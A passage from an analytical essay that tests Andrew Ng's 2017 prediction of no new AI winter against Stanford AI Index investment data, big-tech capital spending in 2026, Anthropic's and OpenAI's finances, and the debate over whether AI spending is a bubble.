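The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, contains a yearly record of investment covering the whole period since Ng's claim. Its figure for corporate investment combines private investment in AI companies, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings.

| Year | Corporate AI investment ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
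|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

The worst year was 2022, when investment fell by 30%, well short of the 50% fall Grunewald used to define a winter. Even the combined fall over the two bad years was only 44%, and investment in 2023 was still nearly four times its 2017 level.

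More than half of the two-year drop was in mergers and acquisitions, which fell from $175 billion to $82 billion. When one company buys another, most of the money goes to the previous owners, so fewer takeovers need not mean less money for research. Private investment, which funds AI companies more directly, fell by 28%. People stayed interested in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of the slump, and the share of organisations using AI in surveys by the consultancy McKinsey rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024 and 88% in 2025.

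The investment totals change between editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put investment in 2024 at $252.3 billion, which is close to the current figure. But the current series shows a 34% rise in 2015 instead of the 49% fall that Grunewald mentioned. A fall just short of the 50% threshold therefore means very little.

The 2025 total is so high that Grunewald's threshold for a winter becomes a poor guide. Investment could fall by half and meet the definition, yet still total about $291 billion, more than in 2024 or any earlier year except 2021. It would have to fall by 91% to return to its 2017 level. A handful of companies could also account for a halving, since 28 of the private deals in 2025 were for more than $1 billion each, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in one of them.

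Still, investment of $291 billion might feel like an AI winter to some of the companies involved. They have taken on costs expecting further growth, and a company that has signed long leases on data centres can't simply return to its 2024 budget.

### Spending in 2026

The Stanford series ends in 2025, but Anthropic's public offering suggests how large the 2026 total will be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that the offering raised $81 billion and that the company, rather than earlier investors, sold nearly all the shares. That is more than all corporate investment in AI in 2018.

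The series also leaves out companies' internal spending on AI, such as the salaries of Baidu's AI staff. This omission matters because Ng was thinking mostly of companies that could pay for AI themselves. The best substitute is capital expenditure, which covers data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the whole year, nearly three times as much as in 2024, and have indicated that they will spend even more in 2027.

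AI is the main reason for the increase, but not all of this spending is for AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud computing division.

### Who is paying

Ng's argument depends on earnings, so it matters where this money comes from.

Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its operating expenses. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which is more than its current revenue can cover.

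OpenAI is much further from breaking even. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays reports that the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months before and about 20% below its target. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), so its loss exceeded its revenue. OpenAI has about $130 billion in reserve, but *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) puts its computing commitments at roughly $750 billion by the end of the decade.

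Two months without growth do not prove that demand has run out. OpenAI's revenue had grown by about half between the second and third quarters, and according to the reports, a disappointing new model caused much of the stall. OpenAI also says that business customers' spending, measured at a yearly rate, doubled in the third quarter. This is an informal measure, and the company would not tell Fortune how it calculates it.

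At their latest rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the four big technology companies are spending on capital. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the four have AI revenue of their own and will use what they are building for years. Google expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres between seven and forty. Even so, sales by the leading AI laboratories could not have paid for the construction.

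Until recently, the big companies' other businesses could pay for this investment. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash from their operations minus capital expenditure, was still positive over the latest twelve months at $62 billion, but it was down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more on capital expenditure than their operations brought in.

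Some of those other earnings are related to AI, because much of Google's and Meta's income comes from advertising, Ng's best example of deep learning making money. The companies' cash flow figures do not separate what deep learning added from what the advertising business would have earned anyway, so nobody can use them to calculate exactly how far AI pays for itself.

Borrowing is making up more of the difference. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets now exceed $4 trillion.

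Some of the investment also returns to the investors as sales. A group including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in the public offering, nearly a third of the total, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Google, Nvidia and AMD also supply Anthropic with computing, and would lose some of those sales if the investment stopped.

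Ng's mechanism is therefore only partly at work. Customers are paying far more for AI than they ever did for expert systems, which makes a complete collapse in funding less likely. But the current level of spending depends on people expecting much higher earnings later. The fourth premise, that money backed by earnings outlasts hype, applies only to the spending that earnings already cover.

### Computing power

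Ng expected the computing power available for neural networks to keep growing for several years. The size of today's networks shows that he was right. The big companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in two years, and their computing power has probably grown faster because hardware keeps improving.

Ng said much less about the cost, which his performance curve left out. Computing costs are now Anthropic's biggest obstacle to profit. A surge in these costs helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. The company had to buy extra capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less.

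The growth in computing power made the products good enough for millions of people to pay for, which supports one part of Ng's argument, but it also caused spending to outpace earnings, which weakens another part.

### The part generative AI played

Ng based his 2017 case on supervised learning, which was enough to support it until 2021. Gilbert + Tobin's *Global trends in AI investment and enterprise deployment*, an Australian law firm's summary of earlier Stanford figures, puts investment in generative AI at under $5 billion in 2021. Almost all of the rise in AI investment from $54 billion in 2017 to $361 billion in 2021 must therefore have come from other kinds of AI.

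In 2025, generative AI received $170.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment, more than three times what it had received the year before. Generative AI is a form of deep learning, so its growth supports Ng's belief that neural networks would last, although he had not predicted generative AI itself.

Subtracting generative AI investment leaves about $174 billion, more than all private AI investment in 2024. But this figure can't show how much the rest of the field would have received without generative AI, or whether Ng would still have been right. The rest of the field might have received more, since some generative AI investors would have backed other AI companies instead. It might also have received much less, because ChatGPT made investors keen on AI in general, and some of the remaining companies probably make things that generative AI needs, such as chips or tools for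 managing data.

It is unclear whether investment would have recovered without ChatGPT. It was falling when ChatGPT appeared and kept falling through 2023. It might have levelled off near $200 billion, or the slump might have lasted long enough to count as a winter.

### Is it a bubble?

A bubble exists if prices or spending are far above what later earnings can justify, so nobody can yet be sure whether AI is in one. The spending is unusually large. 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report on the autumn meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure over the seven years to 2032. That is about 3.6% of GDP a year, a bigger effort than building the railways, the electricity grid or the internet.

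The size of the investment does not by itself make it a bubble. But Google expects a server to last about six years, so money spent on servers has to produce earnings fairly soon. Railways stayed useful for generations after their investors lost money.

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, thinks current expectations for AI are too high. She says people tend to overestimate what a new technology will earn at first and underestimate what it will earn eventually, and she fears investors will pull out if AI does not raise productivity immediately. McKinsey's 2025 survey gives her some support, since fewer than 40% of respondents at companies that regularly used AI said it had improved profitability. The IMF estimates that global growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower if AI disappointed investors and they lost confidence, though it stresses that this is a scenario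 and not a forecast.

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers want more computing than the industry can supply. Anthropic is paying extra for computing at short notice, which it would not need to do if companies had already built too much. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects its cloud division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and told investors, "We can fund this plan." Jassy has an interest in sounding confident. Kevin Warsh, chairman of the Federal Reserve, who has less at stake, expects some turbulence but thinks AI will let the economy produce more without necessarily raising inflation.

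Stanford HAI cites a study in which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The answers implied a total benefit of $172 billion a year. Some defenders of Ng's claim might argue from this that AI is worth far more to people than they pay for it. That is a good reason to expect people to go on using AI, but the value beyond what they pay isn't income that AI companies can use to repay lenders.

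Opinions also differ on how much damage a disappointment would do. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the ratings agency Moody's, points out that the biggest cloud companies began the boom with plenty of cash. The Bank of England is concerned about a wider group, including data centre operators, chip makers and companies set up to borrow on the giants' behalf, and warns that the links between them make trouble in one place more likely to spread. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, says in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia."

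Sheth and the Bank could both be right. Google can survive several bad years, but a company that has borrowed to build data centres for one or two customers may not.

### What Ng thinks now

Ng gave his own answer in late 2025, in *Understanding the AI Bubble*. He thought it depended on which part of AI one meant.

Ng thought applications were getting too little investment. He argued that they have to be worth more than the infrastructure they run on, because their revenue has to pay for it. But venture capitalists had told him that they understood how to spend a billion dollars on infrastructure but did not know how to pick winners among applications. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds new AI companies, so once again he would gain if investors agreed with him.

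He also wanted more capacity for inference, which means running trained models. In early 2024 he had predicted a shortage, partly because AI agents work through a task in many steps and so use a lot of computing. By late 2025 his teams were worried about getting enough capacity. He accepted that investors could lose money by overbuilding, but thought that somebody would use what they built. Anthropic's costs in 2026 suggest that the shortage continued.

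Ng thought model training was the riskiest area of AI investment, and possibly a bubble. Companies were spending billions on models that might lose customers to freely available ones, and rivals could catch up more easily because training a model of any given ability was getting cheaper every year. The evidence since then is mixed. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI's difficulties fit his warning better, because customers who didn't like its new model had good alternatives.

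Ng's worry that a collapse in one part of AI could spread to the rest is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. He imagined investors leaving the whole field "despite the field overall having strong fundamentals", so AI would lose its funding even while it was earning money. He called such a reaction irrational and didn't expect it. He also quoted Benjamin Graham's saying that the market is a voting machine in the short run and a weighing machine in the long run. This makes his position more modest than it was in 2017. He still holds that earnings determine investment in the long run, but he no longer assumes that they sustain it in the meantime, so a winter could happen before then.

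Investors continued to distinguish between AI companies rather than panic during several shocks in late 2026. In the week of Anthropic's offering, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, yet Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed. After the news about OpenAI in December, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell by 12% in a day, while Anthropic's shares barely moved and were still 45% above their offer price. But investors had become choosier. Two Australian data centre companies had postponed their public offerings in October, and OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering both its target and its valuation. No leading laboratory had failed, so the event that worried Ng had not yet happened.
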